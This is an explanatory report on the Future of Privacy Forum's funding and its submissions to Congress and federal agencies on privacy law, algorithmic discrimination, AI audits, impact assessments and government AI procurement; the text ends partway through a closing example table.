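# Future of Privacy Forum comments and testimony on US federal AI policy

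## What the Future of Privacy Forum is and how it addresses the federal government

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation in Washington, D.C., that advises companies, legislators and regulators on the use of personal data and, increasingly, on artificial intelligence. It also has offices in Brussels and Singapore. Christopher Wolf, a privacy lawyer, founded it in 2008. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, was previously chief privacy officer at the advertising company DoubleClick and then at AOL. Alan Raul has chaired the board since April 2024, according to FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

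Much of FPF's daily work is for its members. It tracks bills for them, holds closed meetings for corporate privacy officers (75 meetings and 92 calls in 2024) and writes guides to good practice. ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday helped produce its guide on hiring software. In 2024 FPF opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence, whose founding council includes employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as academics, regulators and a Connecticut state senator. FPF calls itself both "membership-focused" and a public voice for "balanced, technology-optimistic policy".

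The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) takes positions as an organisation in its formal submissions to Congress and federal agencies. Its staff also publish blog posts and fact sheets and give talks, but these are analysis and do not commit FPF to a view.

### Who pays for it

The number of companies backing FPF has grown. Polonetsky (2019), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a Senate committee that more than 150 companies supported FPF, along with foundations. Bertram Lee (2022), then FPF's senior policy counsel for AI, put the number at more than 200 companies and law firms in *Testimony and Statement for the Record of Bertram Lee Jr*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Sponsorship Prospectus 2026* (2026) gives the newest figure, more than 230 corporate members.

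The Future of Privacy Forum lists a seat on its advisory board at $35,000 and its top membership tier at $100,000 or more. Top-tier members may consult FPF staff about their own products and receive "strategic guidance" on public policy. Start-ups and non-profits can join for $15,000. Companies may also sponsor FPF's larger events, for between $3,500 and $15,000 in 2026.

FPF also receives money from foundations and the federal government. The Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, support its work on children's and students' data. In 2024 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy paid for a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, methods of analysing data without exposing the people in it. Tax filings on ProPublica's page for the *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*,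 FPF's legal name, show revenue of $9.12 million and expenses of $13.2 million in 2023.

If all 230 members paid the lowest listed rate, dues would come to about $3.5 million a year; at $35,000 each, they would come to about $8 million. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the price list is undated and some members may pay less than the listed rates. Still, they suggest that corporate dues are a large part of a budget of this size, and quite possibly most of it.

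FPF attaches a standard disclaimer to its submissions. In Lee's testimony it is the first footnote: the views "do not necessarily reflect those of our supporters or our Advisory Board". Advisory board members serve in a personal capacity, and their membership does not mean that their employers endorse FPF's positions. A filing therefore does not necessarily represent the view of Google or Microsoft. The disclaimer covers only endorsement, not how far members' wishes shape a text before FPF sends it, an issue critics have raised since the organisation began.

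When FPF launched, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, repeated a news site's prediction that companies were funding it to keep future privacy rules mild. Soon afterwards, Wolf publicly advised Google to follow the example of AT&T and other carriers on privacy. A vice president of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, then called FPF a "shill" for AT&T, which he described as its sole funder. Polonetsky replied that Wolf's remarks did not reflect FPF's views, according to eWeek's *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack*. The bureau's accusation deserves some skepticism because it represented advertising businesses on the other side of the dispute.

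The best-documented criticism came a decade later in Stoller (2019), *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups*, a Bloomberg Law article about seven think tanks that worked on privacy and took money from the two companies. FPF called both companies "top corporate donors", and its spokesman, Nat Wood, said each had given $25,000 in 2018. Both also had seats on its advisory board, and Google was a client of Wolf's law firm. FPF wanted a federal privacy law that would override state privacy standards and avoid conflict with foreign ones. Stoller found these positions in line with what Facebook and Google wanted. Wood replied that no single company provided a significant percentage of FPF's support and that national foundations also supported it.

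Wood's reply is plausible, since $25,000 is less than an advisory board seat now costs, but it does not address the broader worry about companies as a group. Stoller showed that donors and recipient agreed, but companies may simply give to groups that already think as they do. There is also some evidence that the donors' and recipient's views do not closely match. The Intercept (2019) reported that NetChoice, a lobby group for Facebook and Google among others, backed a federal bill that would not have let consumers sue. In 2022 Lee praised a different bill partly because it let them sue in some circumstances.

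In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky to question FPF's federal grants (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He pointed out that, after President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, FPF had retitled an old press release that tied the grants to the order. The new title mentioned only privacy technology and AI. Cruz also asked how far the grants had influenced FPF's work with state legislators. The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further and stated as fact that FPF had used grant money to promote state AI laws. The retitling is documented, but it doesn't show how FPF spent the money. FPF's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* page describes the organization as a "neutral facilitator" for more than 200 lawmakers who set their own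 agenda. FPF gave up that role in February 2025.

### The law that FPF wants Congress to change

The United States has no baseline privacy law, meaning a federal statute that would set rules for most commercial use of personal data. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector. Lee's testimony lists health care, credit reporting, finance, education records, children's privacy and video rentals among the fields with their own federal rules. Protection depends more on the type of business than on how sensitive the information is. For example, federal health privacy rules cover a blood pressure reading in a hospital's files but usually not the same reading in a fitness app.

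Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, covers much of the rest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises or whose practices do substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. But Section 5 does not list what a company may do with data, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation.

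States have begun to fill the gap with their own privacy laws. When Lee testified, five states (California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut) had passed omnibus privacy laws, which cover personal data across many industries. California's 2018 act is one example, whereas a 2008 Illinois statute covers only biometric records such as fingerprints and face scans. By the end of 2024, nineteen states had omnibus laws by the usual count. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, no state added one in 2025, though nine amended theirs.

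These laws differ most in who may enforce them. A private right of action lets individuals sue over a violation. Under the Illinois statute, for example, a worker can sue an employer who takes their fingerprint without written consent. Most omnibus privacy laws leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. California allows private suits to a limited extent, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC notes in *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025). EPIC regards relying solely on under-resourced attorneys general for enforcement as a sign of a weak law.

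Lee argued that the states were not converging on one standard, so people's rights and companies' duties differed from state to state. EPIC sees a benefit in this variety because states that legislate later can improve on earlier laws. It cites Maryland, which in 2024 limited companies to collecting data reasonably necessary for the product or service a customer requested.

Whether a federal law should end such experiments is a question of preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law to the extent that Congress provides or a conflict requires. A federal statute has barred states from regulating air fares since 1978. Congress can choose how much state law to override. It can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, as the federal health privacy rules do for medical records, or a ceiling, which prevents states from adding them. The 2003 federal law on commercial email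 set a ceiling and overrode a stricter California law that was about to take effect.

Polonetsky urged Congress to pass a baseline privacy law when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 May 2019. According to SIFMA's *Senate Commerce Committee Hearing on Data Privacy* (2019), a summary by a financial industry association, he advised careful drafting on preemption, while two other witnesses, Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU and James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, wanted California's law to serve as a floor. Congress has not settled the matter. In June 2024, a House committee cancelled its session on the most recent major bill at the last minute. The next notable step was a new working group in February 2025, according to the Free State Foundation's *House Commerce Leaders Create Privacy Working Group* (2025).

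AI brings civil rights law into the same debate, mainly through disparate impact. This occurs when a rule or system that is neutral on its face harms a protected group, such as one sex or race, more than others. For example, a hiring program that marks down gaps in employment may reject more women than men, even though nobody designed it to consider sex.

### How a submission reaches the government

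Testimony is the most visible channel. A committee invites a witness, who files a written statement, summarises it aloud and takes questions. Senators may send more questions afterwards, and the official record of the 2019 hearing, *Consumer Perspectives* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2019), includes Polonetsky's answers to one senator. Testimony can lead to changes in a bill, most directly at the markup, when a committee amends the text and votes on it. But members don't have to follow a witness's advice, and a bill that does follow it has no force until both chambers pass it and it becomes law.

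Agencies gather views in writing. In a request for information, or request for comment, an agency publishes a set of questions, usually in the government's daily journal, the Federal Register, and anyone may answer by a deadline. What can come of it depends on the agency's powers:

- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. It can publish a report with recommendations, but it does not regulate AI companies.
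- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can issue guidance that federal agencies must follow. Private companies feel it mainly when they sell to the government.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) can help to write a national strategy, which other parts of government then have to carry out.

Any of them may also read the answers and do nothing.

An advance notice of proposed rulemaking is closer to binding law, but still several steps away from it. In the notice, an agency announces that it is considering a rule and asks whether and how to write one. If it goes ahead, it publishes a proposed text, takes a second round of comments and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law but can be challenged in court. The FTC must begin with an advance notice when it wants to write a rule defining unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5. It has a considerable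 incentive to complete the process, because it can seek civil penalties for knowing violations of such a rule from the first offence.

Comments are never binding, and agencies do not count them as votes. They have some legal weight only when an agency has proposed the text of a rule. The agency must then consider and respond to significant objections, and a court may strike down the rule if it does not. Agencies have no such duty when they issue an advance notice or a request for information, which are the kinds of notice FPF answered in its main agency filings on AI and data. FPF has also commented on proposed text, writing to the FTC in April 2024 about amendments to a rule against impersonating businesses and government. The same year it sent comments on AI to the Department of Transportation and the Federal Communications Commission, among others.

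The government published a request for information on 6 February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) responded on 14 March, only about five weeks later.

| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2019 | Senate Commerce Committee | Federal privacy legislation |
| 13 June 2022 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | American Data Privacy and Protection Act |
| 2022 | FTC | Commercial surveillance and data security |
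| 2023 | NTIA | Privacy, equity and civil rights |
| April 2024 | OMB | AI and privacy impact assessments |
| 14 March 2025 | OSTP | AI Action Plan |

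## Algorithmic discrimination: the submissions to Congress, the FTC and NTIA

Between June 2022 and March 2023, FPF raised the problem of discriminatory software with a House subcommittee, the FTC and NTIA. It made largely the same argument each time, that employers, landlords and lenders increasingly make decisions by analysing personal data and that civil rights laws have struggled to keep pace with the technology. FPF therefore wanted privacy law to include rules against discrimination.

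### The 2022 testimony on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a baseline privacy bill with bipartisan support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Testifies Before House Subcommittee on Energy and Commerce*, it was still a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill, when FPF testified. Lee told the subcommittee that the draft went further on civil rights than any of the five state privacy laws.

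Those laws at most required companies to obey existing anti-discrimination statutes. The ADPPA would have added its own prohibition. Federal law has long barred hotels and restaurants from turning people away because of race, and the draft would have extended that principle to goods and services sold online. Lee's examples were an online marketplace that charges people different prices because of race or gender, and a platform that pays creators differently for the same reason. The ban would have covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination.

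The draft would also have required companies to check software in two ways that none of the five states required. "Large data holders" would have had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment every year. Any company the bill covered, large or small, would have had to evaluate the design and training data of an algorithm it used to handle personal data.

Lee particularly emphasised individual redress. He argued from the history of civil rights enforcement that private lawsuits can hold wrongdoers to account, especially when the victims belong to marginalised groups. The draft let people sue over most of its provisions. California allowed suits only over data breaches and security failures, and the other four states allowed none.

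Lee's comparison holds on these points, but the table attached to his testimony also shows that the states were ahead in one respect. Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia let people opt out of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour, and California was preparing rules on it. The ADPPA gave no right to opt out of profiling, and Lee did not ask for one.

What he did ask for was mostly practical:

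- **Money for the FTC.** The bill gave the agency new rules to write and a new youth privacy division to run, which would take more lawyers and technologists.
- **Ways to update the law.** Lee pointed to the federal law on video rental records, which dates from 1988, when downloading a film would have taken about 100 hours. Congress had to amend it in 2012 to account for online video. He suggested letting regulators revise terms such as "sensitive data".
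- **A better fit with older federal laws.** Under one reading of the draft, teenagers could have sued over misuse of their data while younger children could not.
- **Clearer definitions.** Lee wanted a sharper line between companies that decide how to use data and contractors that merely process it for them. He also wanted a wider exception for research, because the draft covered less than the federal rules on human-subject research do.

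None of these requests concerned the civil rights section. Lee also made no recommendation on preemption, although he called for a "common, workable national standard".

The ACLU (2022) wrote to the committee five weeks later about a revised text and objected mainly to preemption. It welcomed the civil rights provisions but wanted states to be free to pass stronger protections, which the text would have largely prevented. California, for instance, treated racial origin, religious belief and union membership as sensitive data, and the ADPPA did not. Legislators in Massachusetts, New York and Washington would have had to abandon stronger bills they had already introduced.

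Lee's own worry about updating the law strengthens this objection. If the FTC can revise only a few parts of a statute and the states can add nothing, new abuses will go unaddressed until Congress acts. Lee wanted to give regulators more room, whereas the ACLU wanted to leave the states free to act.

The ACLU also found gaps in the civil rights provisions. The revised text exempted data about job applicants, so someone unfairly rejected by hiring software would have had no claim under the bill. The bill largely excluded banks because the FTC does not regulate them, even if they used the same lending software as a covered company. The yearly assessments applied only to companies with more than $250 million in revenue and data on more than five million people or devices, among other conditions, and nobody could sue a company for skipping one. Even the ban on disparate impact, which Lee had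 presented as settled, relied on the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable". Courts had generally read such wording to cover disparate impact, but the Supreme Court had been divided on the question, and the ACLU wanted the bill to name disparate impact explicitly.

Other critics focused on who would assess the algorithms. The Nexus of Privacy's *Automated Systems and Discrimination*, a set of comments for an FTC forum in September 2022, compared the ADPPA with recommendations from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. The Nexus of Privacy objected that the bill would let a company like Facebook assess its own algorithms, assign the work to any employee, consult nobody outside and publish nothing. The ACLU read the bill slightly more generously, as calling for an independent auditor "when possible", but a company could presumably decide that it was not possible.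 The Nexus of Privacy preferred a rival bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, although that bill also asked companies to consult outsiders only "to the extent possible".

### The fate of the bill and its successor

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the ADPPA 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state's law already gave. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

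Early drafts of the ADPPA's successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 (APRA), kept a section called "Civil Rights and Algorithms". As IAPP's *A view from DC* explains, the section would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required basic governance of AI. Unlike the ADPPA, the drafts would also have let people opt out of algorithmic decisions with serious consequences for them.

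The committee's leaders dropped both provisions from their third draft, released on 20 June 2024. Members introduced the bill without them five days later, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) suggested that the cut may have been meant to satisfy Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader.

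If so, it failed. More than 50 civil society groups asked the committee to postpone its session until it restored the protections. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* recounts that on 27 June, five minutes before the session was due to start, a Republican staff member walked in and called it off. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024) presented the cancellation as a response to those groups. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024), a law firm's summary, attributes it to Republican opposition to the private right of action, which was still in the text. The second explanation seems more likely, because Republicans controlled the House and their leaders could block the bill. Either way, the disputes in 2024 were over two of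 the features Lee had praised most in 2022, the civil rights section and the right to sue.

### The 2022 comments to the FTC

In August 2022, while the ADPPA was waiting for a vote, the FTC began considering national privacy rules of its own. Its advance notice of proposed rulemaking, *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security ANPR* (2022), asked whether the agency should write new rules under Section 5 on "commercial surveillance", the FTC's term for nearly any collection, analysis or sale of consumer data.

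FPF answered in November. It still considered a statute from Congress the ideal solution, but it told the agency that clear rules would help individuals and businesses in the meantime, according to *FPF Urges Federal Trade Commission to Craft Practical Privacy Rules*. It mainly proposed that the FTC codify its "common law", the settlements it had reached with individual companies over decades. Privacy lawyers studied these settlements for hints of what the agency would tolerate, but each one binds only the company that signs it. FPF wanted the FTC to turn the recurring terms into rules requiring all companies to publish clear data policies, keep data reasonably secure, honour their privacy promises and not circumvent a person's stated preferences.

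In the last item on this list, FPF asked the agency to say when it considers discriminatory algorithmic decision-making an unfair practice, which factors it weighs, and how its analysis relates to other anti-discrimination law.

That final clause raises a legal difficulty. Under Section 5, substantial harm that consumers cannot avoid is not unfair if benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it. A tenant whom screening software rejects may well suffer such harm, because she probably does not know the software exists. But civil rights law applies a different test, which involves questions such as whether the landlord had a legitimate need for the screening rule and could have met it in a less harmful way, so a company could pass one test and fail the other. FPF asked the FTC to explain how the tests fit together but did not propose an answer in its summary.

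In its comments, *Disrupting Data Abuse* (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), EPIC urged the FTC to prohibit discrimination as an unfair practice. It also wanted to bar companies from letting software make or shape decisions about people until they had shown that the software works, makes few errors and has no unlawful bias. FPF's approach would give companies a clearer idea of what the FTC might punish, while EPIC's would shift the burden of proof to them, requiring evidence before they used a system on anyone. EPIC also wanted companies to disclose the logic and training data of their systems, and it called for bans on purported emotion-recognition software and on facial recognition used to pick one person out of many.

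The two groups also differed over the reuse of data. EPIC considered most uses unfair if they went beyond the purpose for which a company collected the data. FPF wanted a standard that weighs context, people's expectations, harms and benefits, which would give companies more latitude and lead to more disputes in court.

Industry groups opposed any rule. NetChoice, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, told the FTC to use its existing powers against "bad actors", according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Urges FTC To Avoid Privacy Rules, Touts Benefits Of Data*. NetChoice argued that a broad rule would restrict harmless uses of data along with harmful ones, and that companies often cannot tell in advance which data will be useful.

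The think tank TechFreedom made a more constitutional argument, that questions as broad as privacy belonged to Congress and the FTC should continue case by case. MediaPost's *Think Tank Urges FTC To Abandon Privacy Rulemaking* reports that TechFreedom's president, Berin Szoka, said the agency's earlier rules had dealt with "discrete issues", whereas this notice was as broad as the concept of privacy itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) also called on the FTC to halt, arguing that a comprehensive privacy rule exceeded its statutory authority. The Supreme Court had strengthened this objection in June 2022, when it held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a "major question" affecting a large part of the economy.

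In *Record Set*, FPF staff later analyzed a sample of 70 of the more than 1,200 responses. They found that commenters in the sample disagreed most often about the FTC's authority, though most thought the agency could write at least some limited rules. Google, one of NetChoice's largest members, differed from the group on data security, where it was among the commenters who saw a sound legal basis for a rule.

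The submissions in the sample were split on discrimination. An insurance association argued that the FTC Act does not mention discrimination or settle whether disparate impact counts as discrimination. Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, replied that existing civil rights law leaves out many companies, including those that make hiring software, and does not require anyone to measure discrimination.

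The FTC never proposed a rule. In June 2024 advocacy groups were still urging it to publish one, in Fight for the Future's *Letter to FTC on Privacy Protections* (2024). The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that spring, still listed commercial surveillance as a "potential" rule among those likely to affect small businesses and other small entities. The same list in the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, omits it. The omission does not formally withdraw the rule, but in January 2026 the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau had already said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

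The FTC has in effect done what NetChoice and TechFreedom recommended. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)* (2026) calls the agency a "cop on the beat" and promises to enforce existing law. The agency is also rescinding a 2023 policy statement on biometric data, partly because it believes that companies held back new technology for fear of being found to have caused disparate impact. FPF had asked the FTC to explain when discriminatory algorithms are unfair, but the agency now treats findings of disparate impact, the form of discrimination that software is most likely to produce, as a threat to innovation.

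### The 2023 comments to NTIA and the argument about sensitive data

In January 2023 NTIA asked the public how the handling of personal data affects civil rights, in preparation for a report. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) replied on 6 March with three recommendations:

1. NTIA should support a comprehensive federal privacy law that includes civil rights protections for automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects".
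2. It should press federal agencies to take a common approach to privacy, AI and civil rights, both in their guidance to companies and in their own use and purchase of technology.
3. It should keep consulting marginalised groups, and invite them early enough, with enough background and support, for their views to count.

FPF's firmest statement on audits was its second recommendation, which said that agencies using personal data for significant automated decisions, such as those about housing, education or government benefits, should have those systems rigorously evaluated, "including through external auditing and testing where appropriate". FPF cited the Justice Department's fair housing tests, which began in 1991. In a typical test, two people with similar incomes but of different races ask about the same flat, and investigators compare what the landlord tells them. An auditor can test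 software in much the same way by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one trait.

The proposal partly met the ADPPA critics' demand for independent audits, but only for the government's own decisions. FPF had not asked Congress to require outside auditors for companies. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves the choice to the agency being audited, the same weakness as the ADPPA's "when possible".

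FPF then said, as it had also told the FTC, that sensitive data such as a person's race, health or religion can lead to discrimination but is also essential for detecting it. A privacy law that only required companies to collect less of this data could therefore make discrimination harder to find.

Suppose that a lender uses software to decide on 1,000 loan applications. All the numbers here are invented.

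| Applicants | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Black | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A lender with no data on race can see only the bottom row, and it cannot tell from a 60% approval rate whether there is discrimination. Deleting the race field would not have prevented the gap. The software may rely on postcodes, which reveal a good deal about race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

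Suppose the lender removes postcodes and runs the same applications again. The software approves 408 white applicants (68%) and 232 Black applicants (58%), so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10. Without data on race, the lender would see only that total approvals had risen from 600 to 640. The remaining gap does not prove discrimination, since the Black applicants might have had larger debts. To find out, the lender would have to compare Black and white applicants with similar debts, which also requires data on race.

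The argument is sound, but it only supports keeping sensitive data for testing, not using it to make decisions. Once a company holds a record of its customers' race, employees may misuse it and thieves may steal it. FPF asked for "heightened safeguards" in general terms, but its comments to NTIA do not explain how a company should keep its test data away from the people and programs that decide on loans. FPF also argued that small businesses, particularly those owned by women and members of marginalised groups, use sensitive data to serve neglected communities. This argument is weaker, because a business could use the same data to avoid customers of a particular race.

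A lender without such records can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as federal regulators have done when examining lenders. But the estimates are often wrong for individuals, and producing them creates new sensitive data about people who never supplied it.

A company that holds the data may still not examine it. In its comments to the FTC, Google suggested legal protection for companies that audit their systems, because they may fear that a close audit will expose them to liability. US lending rules have long reflected both sides of FPF's argument. They require mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race so that regulators can look for discrimination, but generally forbid other lenders to ask.

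## Impact assessments and procurement: the submissions on AI accountability

In April 2023, a month after FPF's comments on civil rights, NTIA opened a second inquiry, asking how people outside a company can tell whether an AI system is legal, effective and safe (NTIA, 2023). The request for comment had 34 questions, which covered audits, impact assessments and certificates, and whether the government should require any of them. NTIA's model was the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors don't have to take them on trust.

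### NTIA's accountability inquiry

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) attributes about 1,250 to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations. Nearly half of the individuals were alarmed by generative AI's use of copyrighted work, a subject NTIA largely left to other agencies. The debate over audits was therefore mostly among the organisations, about 48% of which were companies and trade associations.

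*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA published in March 2024, quotes FPF's request for an "AI Assessment & Accountability Sandbox". A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision. FPF wanted this one to produce guidance for organisations that were applying existing rules to new technology or preparing for new rules. Its proposal, as quoted, is about complying with rules rather than suspending them. Other commenters wanted more. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and businesses, would have let companies test products that otherwise broke the rules, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, proposed limited indemnity. NTIA did not include a sandbox among its eight recommendations.

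Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information, independent evaluators use it to test the system, and regulators, courts or customers act on the results. Disclosure achieves little if nobody acts on it, so NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed", and that the government make its suppliers and grant recipients adopt sound AI governance.

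Commenters disagreed most about whether audits should be compulsory and who should do them. Consumer Reports wanted developers and deployers of high-risk AI to submit their products to rigorous testing by independent third parties, and wanted public interest researchers to be free to do further checks. In *Comments of Consumer Reports NTIA AI Accountability RfC*, Schwartz and Brookman (2023) treated audits as one part of a wider system of regulation. The organisation also wanted bans on technologies too risky to deploy. EPIC was even more wary of audits that companies run or commission. In a framework published with two other groups and quoted by Goodman, it argued that such audits tend to strengthen the largest firms and overburden small ones.

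Goodman lists the Chamber of Commerce among those who thought voluntary commitments to audits would suffice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023) favours risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law. After NTIA released its accountability report, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that businesses should hire AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers", according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024).

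Omaar has a point about cost, since commenters on both sides told NTIA that qualified evaluators were scarce. But a voluntary system depends on companies with bad products choosing to have them examined. Compulsory audits can fail too, because a company that picks and pays its auditor may pick a lenient one, as the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out. NTIA's answer was federal support for auditors, with the government able to step in where their work fell short.

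Impact assessments were less contentious. Industry groups generally resisted mandates, but *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*, BBB National Programs' analysis of the comments, predicted "little to no pushback" against requiring such assessments. FPF's next two filings concerned impact assessments within the government.

### The April 1 comments: a wider privacy impact assessment

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the main federal policy on AI until January 2025. In early 2024, OMB asked the public two sets of questions under the order, one on privacy impact assessments and one on buying AI.

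Federal agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments since the E-Government Act of 2002. The duty arises before an agency builds or buys a system that handles information about identifiable people. In outline, officials:

1. describe what information the system will collect, and why;
2. set out who will use it and who else will receive it;
3. explain what choice people have about supplying it, and how the agency will protect it;
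4. weigh the risks and decide what to change;
5. send the document to a senior official for review and, where practicable, publish it.

An agency can complete an impact assessment competently and still miss the harm an AI system causes. For example, a program may store applicants' records securely and share them with nobody, but rank the applicants unfairly. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) therefore asked OMB to extend the assessment to every risk from processing personal data, explicitly including algorithmic discrimination. Agencies would have to examine the risks to groups protected by civil rights law. FPF noted that errors in commercial data such as credit reports disproportionately affect people with low incomes and people of colour, and that an AI system trained on such data can carry those errors into decisions about them.

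In FPF's view, an agency might need a separate AI risk assessment for concerns about copyright, jobs and the environment, which may have nothing to do with personal data. To avoid duplication, FPF proposed that the AI assessment incorporate the privacy assessment by reference, provided that the agency had updated the privacy assessment to cover the new tool, and leave out whatever the agency had already analysed. FPF also did not want agencies to run full AI assessments on low-risk uses of data.

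Both ideas come from Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, consider whether that is necessary and proportionate, and manage the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public authorities, and for some private providers of public services, that deploy high-risk AI. Article 27(4) of the Act prevents overlap by letting the fundamental rights assessment merely complement the data protection assessment.

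FPF borrowed the scope and efficiency of this arrangement but not its supervision. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before proceeding. FPF did not ask for an outside body to review US agencies' assessments. The lack of outside review matters more if an agency's AI assessment relies on its privacy assessment, because an error in the privacy assessment then carries over unless someone re-examines it.

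FPF's third request was that assessments distinguish between developers and deployers. A developer knows how it trained a tool and where the tool fails. A deployer knows who will be subject to it and what happens to them afterwards. As a model, the Future of Privacy Forum offered two lists of disclosures from its 2023 guide to hiring software, here condensed:

| Developer tells deployer | Deployer tells individual |
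|---|---|
| Intended uses, and uses to avoid | That an AI tool is in use, and for what |
| How it trained the tool, and the tool's known limits | How the developer trained the tool |
| Whether anyone assessed the tool for discriminatory bias | How the tool affects the decision |
| Whether it uses deployers' or individuals' data for further training | Whether personal data goes to third parties or into training |
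| Options for privacy, security and human oversight | Alternatives, and accommodations for disabled people |

The entry on bias is weak because a developer must disclose whether anyone assessed the tool for bias but need not hand over the results. The individual's list does not mention bias testing. Companies that sell or run hiring software helped write the guide, which may explain the wording, but FPF may equally have chosen that wording as a first step it thought companies would accept.

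NTIA's inquiry produced no consensus on how to divide these duties. The Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on deployers, who in its view make the decisions that matter most to society. Goodman concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable, and that deployers should also tell developers about changes they had made and harms they had seen. FPF's lists cover only what developers should tell deployers and what deployers should tell individuals, but four weeks later FPF addressed what deployers should report back to developers.

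### The April 29 comments: how agencies should buy AI

The federal government is one of the largest buyers of AI, so its contract terms can become the norm for products sold to everyone else. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) made three recommendations on how OMB should use that power.

FPF's first recommendation was that contracts say who is responsible for disclosure, testing, evaluation and impact assessment, with heavier duties for riskier uses. Many vendors sell tools adapted from another company's model, and an agency that modifies a tool may itself count as a developer. FPF therefore warned against relying solely on its own distinction between developers and deployers, and wanted each contract to name the parties and their tasks. The agency would always do some of the testing, because only it can judge whether a tool suits its own setting. FPF also suggested a formal channel for reporting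 bugs and inaccurate results to the vendor, as buyers of cloud software already have.

Its second recommendation was a "fitness test" to establish that a product meets the Privacy Act of 1974 and related standards. The Act allows federal agencies to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to their work, gives people a right to see and correct their records, and requires that records used to make a determination about someone be accurate, relevant, timely and complete. FPF thought the last requirement clearly applied to AI that contributes to such determinations. It was less sure about training data, since it is not obvious how an agency could delete one person's inaccurate information from the training data of a tool already in use. FPF did not specify who would run the test or what a product would have to do to pass.

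The third submission extended the April 1 request to procurement, saying that agencies should analyse the risks to individuals and communities, especially marginalised ones, before buying AI systems. FPF added that a developer's help in detecting bias may be necessary but not always sufficient, because personal data can enter at any stage, including when an official uses the finished system.

Neither filing asked for outside auditors, though FPF had asked NTIA for them, with qualifications, in March 2023. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group had gone much further. In a comment that Goodman cites, it proposed that agencies hire an independent evaluator when they buy an AI tool, using a Department of Defense contracting method. This would also ease the problem of lenient auditors, because the agency, not the seller, would choose the evaluator.

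### An example: ranking applications for benefits

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications for rent assistance and has money for 2,000. It buys a tool that ranks the applications by urgency. The vendor built the tool on another company's model and added commercial data about household finances. The right-hand column below is inference from FPF's two filings, which do not discuss such a tool.

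| Stage | What FPF asked for | What this would probably mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | A privacy assessment that covers discrimination; a Privacy Act fitness test; a contract that assigns each task | The agency ranks old applications with the tool and compares the results by race, sex and disability. The vendor obtains training details from the model's maker. |
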